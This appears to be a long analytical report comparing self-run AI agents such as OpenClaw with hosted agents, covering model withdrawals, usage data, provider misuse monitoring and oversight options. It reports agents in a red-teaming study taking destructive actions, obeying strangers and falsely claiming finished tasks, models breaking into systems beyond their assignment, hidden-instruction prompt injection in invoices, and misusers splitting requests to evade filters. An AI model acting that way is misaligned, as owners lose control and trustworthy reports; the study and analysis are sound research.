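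Owners do use other powers. After a failure, people in Ma and colleagues' sample often changed the model, moved to another host or gave the agent easier work, and carried on. One planned to remove a small Qwen model, try Google's Gemma and move to a cloud service if that failed too. Hosted agents seldom allow this kind of experiment. The approval rate alone would therefore underestimate owners' control, because they exercise much of it between tasks.

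### When Anthropic changed its subscriptions

On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw's users kept their harness, memory files and machines, but the price of the model changed at once, and they learned how much their agents depended on another company.

Anthropic had a clear commercial reason to change its terms. Axios likened the old arrangement to a buffet, where a fixed price works only if most customers eat moderately. People stop typing questions into a chatbot when they go to bed, but an agent can run every half-hour through the night, sending its instructions to the model again each time. Forrester described a bill of $25 to $50 a day, which would come to $750 to $1,500 a month, far more than an ordinary subscription. If Anthropic had kept the old terms, lighter users would have been paying for the heaviest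 ones.

A Reddit user in Ma and colleagues' sample objected to such restrictions, arguing that having paid for a certain number of tokens, they should be able to use them through "whatever appropriate means I can". This argument is strong if a subscription sells a fixed quantity, but weaker if the company sets a generous limit because it expects few people to reach it. Critics could also point out that the new rule favoured Anthropic's own software, which subscriptions still covered. A company worried only about cost could have charged for heavy use in any harness. The separate credit that Anthropic introduced in May partly addressed this objection.

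Some users looked for a cheaper way to run their agents instead of giving them up. One user in Ma and colleagues' study wrote that they got more use of Claude models from a $40 subscription to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, than from Claude accounts costing $100. Another was tired of how quickly OpenClaw spent money on tokens and moved everything to local models. These posts don't show how many people did the same, or whether Anthropic's change caused it. The study covers nine weeks before the change and three weeks after, but doesn't compare the two periods.

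By December, no Claude model was among the ten that OpenClaw users used most on OpenRouter.

| Company | Models in the top ten | Tokens in a month | Share of the top ten's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 1 | 3.03 trillion | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.91 trillion | 34% |
| MiniMax | 1 | 1.41 trillion | 17% |
| Z.ai | 2 | 0.69 trillion | 8% |
| Nvidia | 1 | 0.35 trillion | 4% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.13 trillion | 1% |

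Four of these companies are Chinese, and together they handled about 95% of the top ten's tokens. Cost is the most likely explanation, since even small price differences add up when an agent runs all day. But the ranking exaggerates the shift away from American models. As OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains, it counts only requests sent through OpenRouter, so it misses people who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly or run a local model.

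For the same reason, the ranking can't show what share of OpenClaw's users rent their model, but it does show that renting is common among people who run their own harness.

The April change shows what these users gain from owning the harness. They could switch OpenClaw to another company's model and keep everything they had taught it, although the new model might follow the old instructions less well. A subscriber whose agent's memory was stored on Anthropic's servers would have found it much harder to leave. Most of this benefit comes from keeping the harness and memory independent of the model company, which an independent hosting company could also do.

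OpenClaw's users also account for very little of the surge in rented open models. At November's rate, OpenRouter would process about 900 trillion tokens a month. The 8.5 trillion from OpenClaw's top ten models would be about 1% of that.

### Competition from hosted agents

For most of the time that OpenClaw was spreading, people who wanted an always-on agent they could message from their phone had few hosted options. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet arrived only in the autumn of 2026. Many early users may therefore have installed OpenClaw for what it could do, and put up with the work of running it. This is consistent with Du's finding that OpenClaw's advantage over other tools had the strongest influence on people's attitudes.

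Hosted agents reached many more people. About 2.5 million people, a quarter of Muse's 10 million users, were active on any given day, probably several times the number of active OpenClaw agents in the world. Meta could advertise Muse to people who already used its apps, so the difference doesn't reliably show how few people want control. But OpenClaw reached far fewer people even though it was free, had enormous publicity and came out ten months earlier.

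Hosted agents also compete on the things OpenClaw's users write about most. A company can employ engineers to keep an agent working, charge a fixed monthly price and remove the need to install anything. It can't as easily let users choose any model, rewrite the harness, or keep the agent's memory in files they can take elsewhere. A user who insisted on control would stay with OpenClaw for these reasons.

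The arrival of Muse, Dots and Duet should therefore begin to separate people who wanted to run their own agent from those who simply wanted an agent. If most of OpenClaw's users were waiting for an easier product, its use should fall sharply. In early December, three months after Muse came out, OpenClaw still ranked ninth in daily use among the apps on OpenRouter. Some of its users have evidently stayed, but one month's ranking can't show how many left.

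## What users did when a provider took a model away

If losing a hosted model makes people want to own one, they should want it most in the weeks after a provider withdraws the model. Three withdrawals since 2023 upset enough people that researchers studied their reactions.

| What users lost | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic role-play in the companion app Replika | Replika's owner, after an order from an Italian regulator | About seven weeks from 3 February 2023, for existing users |
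| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | OpenAI | A few days in August 2025, then for good from 13 February 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, under an order from the US government | 12 June to 1 July 2026 |

Replika's users, and many of those who protested over GPT-4o, valued the model as a companion. They were probably more attached to it than a household would be to an agent that pays its bills, and may have depended on it less for practical work.

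### Replika's companions

About half of Replika's users treat its AI companion as a romantic partner, and subscribers could once have erotic conversations with it. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, tightened the app's age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country. Companions now answered erotic messages with "let's change the subject".

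*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts made on Reddit's Replika forums in January and February 2023. Before the change, users wrote 93 posts a day, of which 23 were negative. After it, they wrote 374 a day, of which 141 were negative. Negative posts didn't become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and in 60 of them the writer linked their sadness to changes in their companion.

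Many users wanted their money back. The word "refund" appeared in 3 posts before the change and 321 after it, or 3.3% of the later posts. Asking for a refund suggests someone means to leave, but De Freitas and colleagues had no data on cancelled subscriptions. Other users stayed and looked for ways around the filter. The posts came from 3,784 people, and Replika had 2.5 million active users, according to the paper, so most users' reactions are unknown.

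On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version of their companion. The Reddit data end before then, so they can't show whether this satisfied users. De Freitas and colleagues instead tested the effect of offering a way back in an experiment that asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the update made the companion cold, users' expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100. With the option to return to the old version, the average was 39, still far above the 8 among people whose companion stayed the same and who weren't offered a way back.

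When the companion hadn't changed, an option to return to the old version raised mourning from 8 to 16. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the option made people wonder whether the update had changed something. A customer of a hosted model can't easily check whether it has changed, but someone with a copy of the weights knows the model is the same until they replace it.

An upgrade can also feel like a loss. In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more after an update that improved their companion's language skills than after one that changed nothing (21 versus 14). Someone who runs a local model can decline an upgrade, but a provider usually decides for all its customers at once.

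None of this shows whether Replika's users wanted to run a companion themselves. They had little chance to in early 2023, when local models were still weak.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many of them protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT the following February, with about two weeks' notice.

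*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). One person wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI could meet that demand by offering GPT-4o again, without giving anyone a copy of it.

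Lai found few accounts of people moving to another service. Many users thought their companion was inseparable from GPT-4o, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, had more varied reactions. Lai cites a study by Jaime Banks in which some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere because they thought of it as something they could move.

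Rui's owner could have kept the companion's memory by exporting every conversation and still lost Rui. Keeping Rui would have required the model's weights, which OpenAI did not release.

A larger study shows how rarely people asked for them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to classify them. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 27,560 contained a demand. The table lists the main demands, and a post could contain several.

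| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain itself and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaved | 20.8% |
| More control over which model one uses | 19.8% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Compensation or another remedy | 1.1% |

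The 3.5% includes people who wanted OpenAI to preserve old versions as well as those who wanted to run the model themselves, so demand for the weights was lower. That demand seems to have come more from principle than from attachment. Posts that asked for preservation or independent use appealed to the public interest or social ethics more often than posts that asked for access (27% versus 12%), and to trust or a relationship with the model less often (15% versus 25%).

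These percentages are provisional because Wu has checked how reliably the posts were sorted by people's reasons, but not yet by their demands. The hashtag also attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, and someone who had moved to Claude or installed a local model had less reason to post. The 2.3% of posts mainly about alternatives therefore probably understates how many people switched.

The final retirement is a better test than the removal in August, because users had six months to prepare and OpenAI didn't reverse it. Posting peaked around 13 February and then gradually declined. OpenAI still offered developers a fixed November 2024 version of GPT-4o, though not the later version that ChatGPT users knew. A determined user could have kept something close to the old model by renting this version and running their own harness. Neither Lai nor Wu had data on how many people did this, cancelled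 their subscriptions or stayed with GPT-5.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. The government was concerned about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models kept working. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter.

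People who owned their harness, the program that runs their agents, lost the model too. In *Tech Things*, theahura (2026) describes an agent that stopped that Friday evening while building a game. The writer's team had built its own harness, so theahura first tried another way of paying for the model and then looked for a fault in the harness, until a friend explained what had happened.

Unlike the other two withdrawals, this one has usage data from the weeks around it. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses OpenRouter's records to compare Anthropic with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released within days of the order. The table counts only input tokens, and its totals are approximate.

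| Week in June | Anthropic's tokens | Anthropic's share | GLM-5.2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 4.6 trillion | 19.1% | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 6.0 trillion | 20.7% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 5.7 trillion | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 5.6 trillion | 17.6% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the 3.1 percentage points that Anthropic lost. But the week of Fable 5's release is a poor baseline, because many customers were trying the new model. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its token volume rose by about a fifth. GLM's rise from zero is also exaggerated, because the same source's daily figures show that an older version, GLM-5.1, already had nearly 2% of the tokens in early June.

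The daily figures also suggest that the withdrawal alone sent few people to GLM. GLM-5.1 averaged 63 billion tokens a day before the order, then processed 42 billion on the Saturday after it, 36 billion on the Sunday and 50 billion on the Monday. Use jumped to 231 billion only on the Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 appeared on OpenRouter. If losing Fable 5 had made customers urgently want an open model, some should have turned to GLM-5.1 before then. They may have needed a few days to react, or GLM-5.1 may not have been good enough, but a new model at about a tenth of Fable 5's price would have attracted customers anyway. Asplund also dates the move to Chinese open models on OpenRouter to March, well before the order.

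Customers who did switch to GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter moved to another host, but no single company could withdraw the model. Few could have run it at home, because it doesn't fit on a gaming graphics card.

When Fable 5 returned, customers got worse terms. The new filter sent more ordinary coding requests to an older model, and Anthropic planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 after the first week. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about both. Anthropic then postponed the charge several times and, from 20 July, included the model in its more expensive subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps to a lesser extent from the open-weight Kimi 3. If that is right, subscribers got better terms mostly because they could switch to another hosted model.

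### What firms and governments concluded

Companies that use AI learned from June to have another model ready. *Quantitative Analysis* cites a warning from the software company TrueFoundry about depending on "a single model from a single provider", and advice from the Cloud Security Alliance that firms consider export controls when they buy AI. It also cites Forrester's judgement that Anthropic's direct losses were limited because firms had had only three days to build anything on Fable 5. A firm can get a backup by opening an account with a second closed-model company, and needs open weights only if it fears losing both suppliers at once.

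Governments outside the United States have more reason to fear that, since Washington could give OpenAI or Google the same order. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who expects companies and governments to explore models from Mistral, Cohere and Chinese developers. Sung Kim, the founder of the South Korean AI company Upstage, called for the country to become "as self-reliant as we can". The newsletter *Intelligence Becomes Contraband* reports that European officials called the shutdown a wake-up call, and it describes a debate in India about a national AI fund and open-source models. Japan, according to Gordon, suggested instead that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would leave it dependent on the same government.

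Some of these people also had a commercial interest. Z.ai said advanced AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules" in the week it released GLM-5.2, and Upstage develops Korean models. South Korea's state-backed competition for Korean models was under way before the withdrawal. The withdrawal gave supporters of national AI a much better argument, but these statements came within days of it and don't show that anyone changed their spending.

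National control of AI also differs from personal control. If India or South Korea built its own model and ran it in a national data centre, a household there would still use a hosted assistant, and the government might find it easier to demand access to the household's data. However, if a government paid for a model and released the weights, people could run it themselves, whatever the government's motives.

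### From losing a model to owning one

Luka, OpenAI and Anthropic did not release the weights of the models they took away, so most of these users could only have run a different and usually weaker model at home. Low demand for local models after a withdrawal may therefore mean only that people wanted the original back. A better test would come if a company stopped hosting a popular model that had public weights and was small enough to run on a home computer. Users could then keep the same model by doing some work, and the number who did so would indicate how much they wanted to keep it.

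Losing a model could also affect which one people choose next. Someone who grieved for GPT-4o might pick an open-weight model for their next companion so that no company could take it away. Neither posts under a protest hashtag nor OpenRouter's totals for a single month would show this. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more and compare them with similar people who had not lost a model.

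An interruption like the one in June is a weak reason for a household that only wants its bills paid to buy hardware. If its hosted agent saves five hours a month, worth $120, and stops for 19 days with no substitute, the household loses about $76. Avoiding that loss once a year would be worth a little over $6 a month, less than half of the extra $15 a month that a self-run agent costs. The loss in June would have been smaller because Anthropic's older models kept working. A second hosted provider would offer much the same protection as a self-run agent, as long as the household could move its agent's memory there.

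## What can be seen of hosted and self-run agents

In June 2026, a US government order could cut off everyone's access to Claude Fable 5 because one company ran every copy. No order could have done that to an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Hosting also affects who can notice that an agent has gone wrong or is being used for fraud, and what they can do about it.

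### Who can see and stop what

Suppose one of the adults in the household with the shared mailbox has the agent send invoices for work that nobody did. The recipients may complain and the bank may notice odd payments, whoever runs the agent. The table shows who else could see what is happening or step in.

| | Hosted assistant | Own harness, rented closed model | Own harness, rented open-weight model | Fully local agent | Hosted agent under confidential computing |
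|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read requests | Provider | Model company | Inference provider | User only | User only |
| See actions | Provider | User; model company in part | User; inference provider in part | User only | User only |
| Refuse a request | Model and provider's filters | Model and company's filters | Model and any filters the inference provider runs | Model, unless the owner has removed its safeguards | Model and any filters inside the sealed system |
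| Suspend an account | Provider | Model company | Inference provider | Nobody | Provider |
| Repair a fault | Provider | User for the harness, company for the model | User for the harness; user or inference provider can replace the model | User | Provider |
| Trace an act to a person | Provider | Model company | Inference provider | No AI company | Provider knows the customer but not the requests |

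When people run their own harness, the company behind the model sees the agent's actions only as text. If the model outputs a request to send an invoice and the harness returns a message that it was sent, the company can't check the mailbox to confirm it. If the company suspends the account, the user can connect another model the same day.

An account with a provider usually includes payment details and an internet address, which police can request. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for data. If the agent is fully local, police could probably still find out who sent the invoices by going to the email company and the bank. But they would have no provider's record of what that person asked the agent to do, which might be the best evidence of whether a false invoice was fraud or the agent's mistake. They would have to seize the computer, and it would have the logs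 only if the owner had kept them.

The table assumes that the company people pay is the one that runs the model, which isn't always true. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used outside harnesses such as OpenCode. Xiaomi saved its customers' sessions, often run through OpenClaw or OpenCode, and later fed them to Claude to make training data. The sessions included names, email addresses and company data.

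Anthropic competes with these companies and so has an interest in discrediting them, but it received the requests and was well placed to know. Some people who ran their own harness and rented a model from its developer therefore had another company handling their data without their knowledge. They could have avoided this by renting the same weights from an unrelated inference provider, although customers can't easily check what any provider does with a request.

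### What hosted monitoring catches

Anthropic finds misuse through automatic detection tools, its enforcement team, tips from partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Investigators then try to work out who is responsible, and the company bans the accounts. The company's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and counts accounts separately for each case.

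| Operation | Accounts | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 1 | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 sites, with few real readers |
| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | 1 | Designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards, and already installed |
| Two Iranian surveillance units | 16 | A browser extension was collecting people's identities |
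| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | 29 | At least 300 false stories |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days |

The number of accounts involved is a poor measure of the harm done. A consultant with one subscription built most of a national surveillance system, while a lone propagandist in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts to get around limits and avoid detection.

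Broader totals are also hard to interpret. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis covered only cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans was higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can contain one account or hundreds.

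Monitoring works best when people use a hosted model for something that takes time to prepare. A social media company normally sees a propaganda campaign only once the posts are circulating, whereas an AI company may see someone planning the campaign and writing the posts. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they found an audience.

Anthropic can also see activity that governments usually have to reconstruct from captured equipment. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and returned within hours of an apparently failed test firing to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the company banned the accounts. By then the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

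Refusals can limit harm even when nobody closes the account immediately. One researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic judged could give only limited, mostly clerical help. Someone with a local model would have faced no such filter, but could have used only a model that their computer could run.

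In other cases, providers acted only after people were harmed. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. For about three weeks, they used a Claude account key stolen from one victim to attack other organisations. An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose own messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars each. OpenAI could not verify the losses. It began investigating only after a lead from WhatsApp.

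### What providers miss

A provider that can read every request may still not recognise misuse. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the customer was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. An Iranian malware developer split work into small web development tasks that looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well against these small tasks. A false invoice would be even harder to spot because it looks just like a real one.

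Providers also often don't know who their users are. Some of the people in Anthropic's report bought access from unauthorised resellers, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Others used stolen keys, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. One hacker used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. If someone stole the key that the household's OpenClaw agent uses to reach a rented model, the model company's records would show the thief's activity as the household's.

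Bans may not last. One platform resold Claude to virus researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate, partly through a service that kept no record of their requests. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The operator also changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

This kind of switching limits what any one company can learn. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who seemed to use several AI models for one operation. The dating studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and an image model for profile pictures. Anthropic can't see what happens to an influence campaign's material after it leaves Claude, so it relies on outside researchers and other companies to find out. Some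 investigations also begin with tips from outsiders. A group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Publication can also be slow. The French agency's sites posted near-identical articles within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's public account came out a year later, although the company shares some findings privately sooner.

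Commercial interests may also influence which cases a company chooses to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that posted complaints about data centres and American technology policy. Related accounts on X made false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI rated the campaigns' reach at the lowest level on a standard scale, but they concerned its own industry and reputation.

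These misuse reports cover customers who break the rules. They don't count the times a hosted agent harmed someone by mistake or did something its user never asked for, even though OpenAI saw models break into systems outside their assignment in its own experiments. A household that chooses a hosted agent because a company is watching it can learn from the reports how the company handles misuse, but not how often its agents go wrong.

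### What internet scans find

Outsiders normally can't read a self-run system's requests, but they can find some of these systems from the internet. Ollama, which runs local models, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless someone changes a setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study SentinelLABS published in January 2026 with help from the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for copies of Ollama that anyone could reach. Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 machines in 130 countries and recorded which models each machine had and which functions it offered.

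Most of these machines were reachable only now and then. The scans found 36% of them just once, while the 13% seen more than 100 times (about 23,000 machines) accounted for 76% of all sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 21,100 machines on a single day around September 2025. The scans' total is therefore a fair count of machines exposed at some point, but about eight times too high as an estimate of how many are exposed at once. It may also count some home computers more than once, because a home connection's address can change.

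Many of the machines were not in people's homes. By one classification of their networks, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet connections. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and 32% belonged to the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the machines. China had a little over 30% of the machines, according to The Hacker News (2026), and Beijing had 30% of China's. Someone who knows a machine's network can identify only the internet or hosting company, which then has to identify its customer.

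Over 48% of the machines listed tool calling as a capability, which an agent needs in order to act. SentinelLABS considers these machines the greatest risk, because a stranger might be able to use them to take actions as well as produce text. But listing the capability doesn't show that anyone has connected the model to a mailbox or a bank account, so the figure is not a count of agents.

Scans provide even less evidence about misuse. SentinelLABS found at least 201 machines, about 0.1% of the total, with stock "uncensored" instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers could see only instructions that a machine returned when queried, and they could not see what anyone used the models for. The count could therefore include a machine used to write crime novels and miss one where an unaltered model was used to write scam messages.

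The biggest gap in these scans is that they miss properly configured local models. They don't detect people who install Ollama and leave the setting alone, or people who use other programs. They mostly count people who opened their machines to the internet, by mistake or on purpose, and don't provide a reliable way to estimate how many others there are. The March estimate of 500,000 reachable copies of OpenClaw has the same weakness. An exposed OpenClaw gateway could be more dangerous than an exposed model, since it may give access to its owner's files and accounts.

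Exposure also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for what a machine does. A stranger who finds an exposed model can use it to write spam while its owner pays for the electricity. If the machine can also reach other websites, the stranger's traffic may appear to come from an ordinary home. SentinelLABS describes these as risks but doesn't measure how often they happen. If the police traced a scam to the household's computer, they would still have to find out whether anyone in the house was behind it.

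### Harm to the owner

Security research on self-run agents is mostly about protecting owners, because harm to owners is easier to observe than harm that owners use their agents to do to others. People whose agent has leaked their passwords want to know why and have good reason to report it, and researchers can reproduce the failure in a laboratory. People who use an agent to send false invoices keep quiet about it.

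For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts, memory and control of their own rented virtual machines. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many of them tried to make the agents misbehave. In eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and got stuck in wasteful loops. One agent was supposed to protect a secret but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program.

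In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. An agent might say it had deleted confidential information that was still there. One apparent advantage of self-hosting is that only the owner can see what the agent does, but an owner who relies on the agent's summary may not see much. For example, the agent might say it had paid the electricity bill, and the owner might learn otherwise from a reminder.

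The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, and the researchers were encouraged to break them. Some of the researchers' attempts failed, including one to get an agent to help forge emails. Much of the risk came from giving a model tools and access, which hosted agents also have. The study didn't include a hosted agent for comparison.

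Flaws in the software add to these risks. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw has had more than 100 published security vulnerabilities since its release, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. It also cites the malware-checking service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious "skills" in February 2026. Skills are add-ons that tell an agent how to do new tasks, and can include their own programs.

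These counts don't show that OpenClaw is less secure than a hosted agent. Many people inspect its public code, and its vulnerabilities are published, while a company can fix a flaw in its own service without telling anyone. Hundreds of malicious skills are also a small share of the more than one million that marketplaces offered a few months later, although even one could do a lot of damage if many people installed it.

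Hosted and self-run agents differ more clearly in how they are repaired. A provider can fix a hosted agent for all its customers at once, but OpenClaw owners each have to install the update themselves. Some don't, like the Reddit user who stopped updating because every new version broke something. That owner may keep a known flaw for months.

Pirch and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one designed mainly for security and one that runs an agent inside a protective layer. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. All four agents gave the model trusted instructions and untrusted text together, so if a fake plumbing invoice contained a hidden instruction to forward the clinic's letter, the household's agent might follow it. The researchers concluded that well-known operating-system techniques could fix many of the problems, but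 that some of what people want agents to do is insecure by design.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) separates attacks from "harmful misoperation", in which an agent misreads a vague request and deletes the wrong files or sends something to the wrong person. The paper presents a framework rather than a test, but the distinction matters for oversight. If the household's agent sends a private letter to the plumber by mistake, the owner may want help preventing it from happening again. An owner who meant to send false invoices will avoid anyone who offers help.

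### Open-weight models in real incidents

People can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and how much this matters depends on how often they use such models to do harm. Most of the evidence comes from providers of hosted models, which learn about the use of local models only when the same people also use a hosted one.

The clearest case is the surveillance system in Mali. The consultant used Claude to design and write the software, but the finished system ran on local models in the country. It could produce a report on the owner of any phone number, and the consultant had removed the court-order check from that feature. Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

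OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a better-known case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The posts OpenAI found had almost no audience.

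The same user's reports described teams testing local copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight models. They also mentioned plans for a large influence operation that would run partly on Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used the models, but it had found earlier users in China who wanted open-weight models for monitoring social media and writing phishing emails. Anthropic reports that a Chinese military researcher used Claude to write software for choosing air-defence targets and connected the software to a self-hosted model.

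People who misuse AI also often seem to prefer hosted models. The operators in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers, stolen keys and networks of false accounts to reach Claude, although they could have freely downloaded a model. The Chinese groups that OpenAI banned in June 2026 used ChatGPT even though the police user's reports had favoured local Chinese models. OpenAI didn't know why, but the simplest explanation is that hosted models were better or easier to use.

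None of this shows what share of incidents involve open-weight models. Suppose 100 criminal groups use local models and ten of them also have a ChatGPT or Claude account. OpenAI and Anthropic could discover at most those ten, and they would publish only some of those cases. Scans wouldn't find all the others, because a careful criminal has no reason to leave a model open to the internet. Victims usually can't tell which model wrote a scam message.

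A better estimate would have to start from the incidents. Investigators could take a random sample of fraud cases or break-ins, examine the seized computers and record which models, if any, the offenders had used. The providers' reports and the Ollama scans contain no such data.

The providers' reports may become less informative as open-weight models improve. The best open-weight models already trail closed models by only months on cybersecurity, and Anthropic reports that ready-made attack harnesses are free to download. If local models become good enough for most criminal work, fewer people will use stolen keys and false accounts. Providers would then find fewer cases even if misuse were growing.

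## Ways to oversee agents that no provider hosts

When a household runs its agent entirely at home, no AI company can read its requests or suspend its account. Others, from the developer that trains the model to the bank that handles a payment, can still prevent some harm. The table compares what they could do about an owner who sends false invoices, an agent that pays the wrong person by mistake, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

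| Where oversight acts | False invoices | Mistaken payment | Biological weapon | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Little effect | Little effect | Can delay or stop a release | None |
| Filtered training data | No effect | No effect | Makes the knowledge harder to get | None |
| Model libraries and add-on markets | Little effect | Can remove faulty or malicious add-ons | Can remove some altered models | Low, unless downloading requires proof of identity |
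| Agent identifiers | Help to trace the owner | Help to trace the owner | Little effect | Can link a person's activities |
| Banks and websites | May block a payment | May block or reverse it | DNA sellers can refuse orders | Low for banks, possibly high for websites |
| Owner's monitor | No effect | Can stop it | No effect | Low if it runs at home |
| Liability | Deters owners who expect to be found | Compensates the victim | Little effect | Investigators may need the agent's logs |

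### Testing a model before release

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. In April 2025, OpenAI learned that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter people excessively and encourage self-harm, so it went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, which has had more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had proved dangerous, OpenAI could not have taken back the copies.

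Testers of an open-weight model also have to consider what it could do after someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make GPT-OSS as dangerous as possible before releasing it. The company gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. It also trained the model to break into practice computer systems. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

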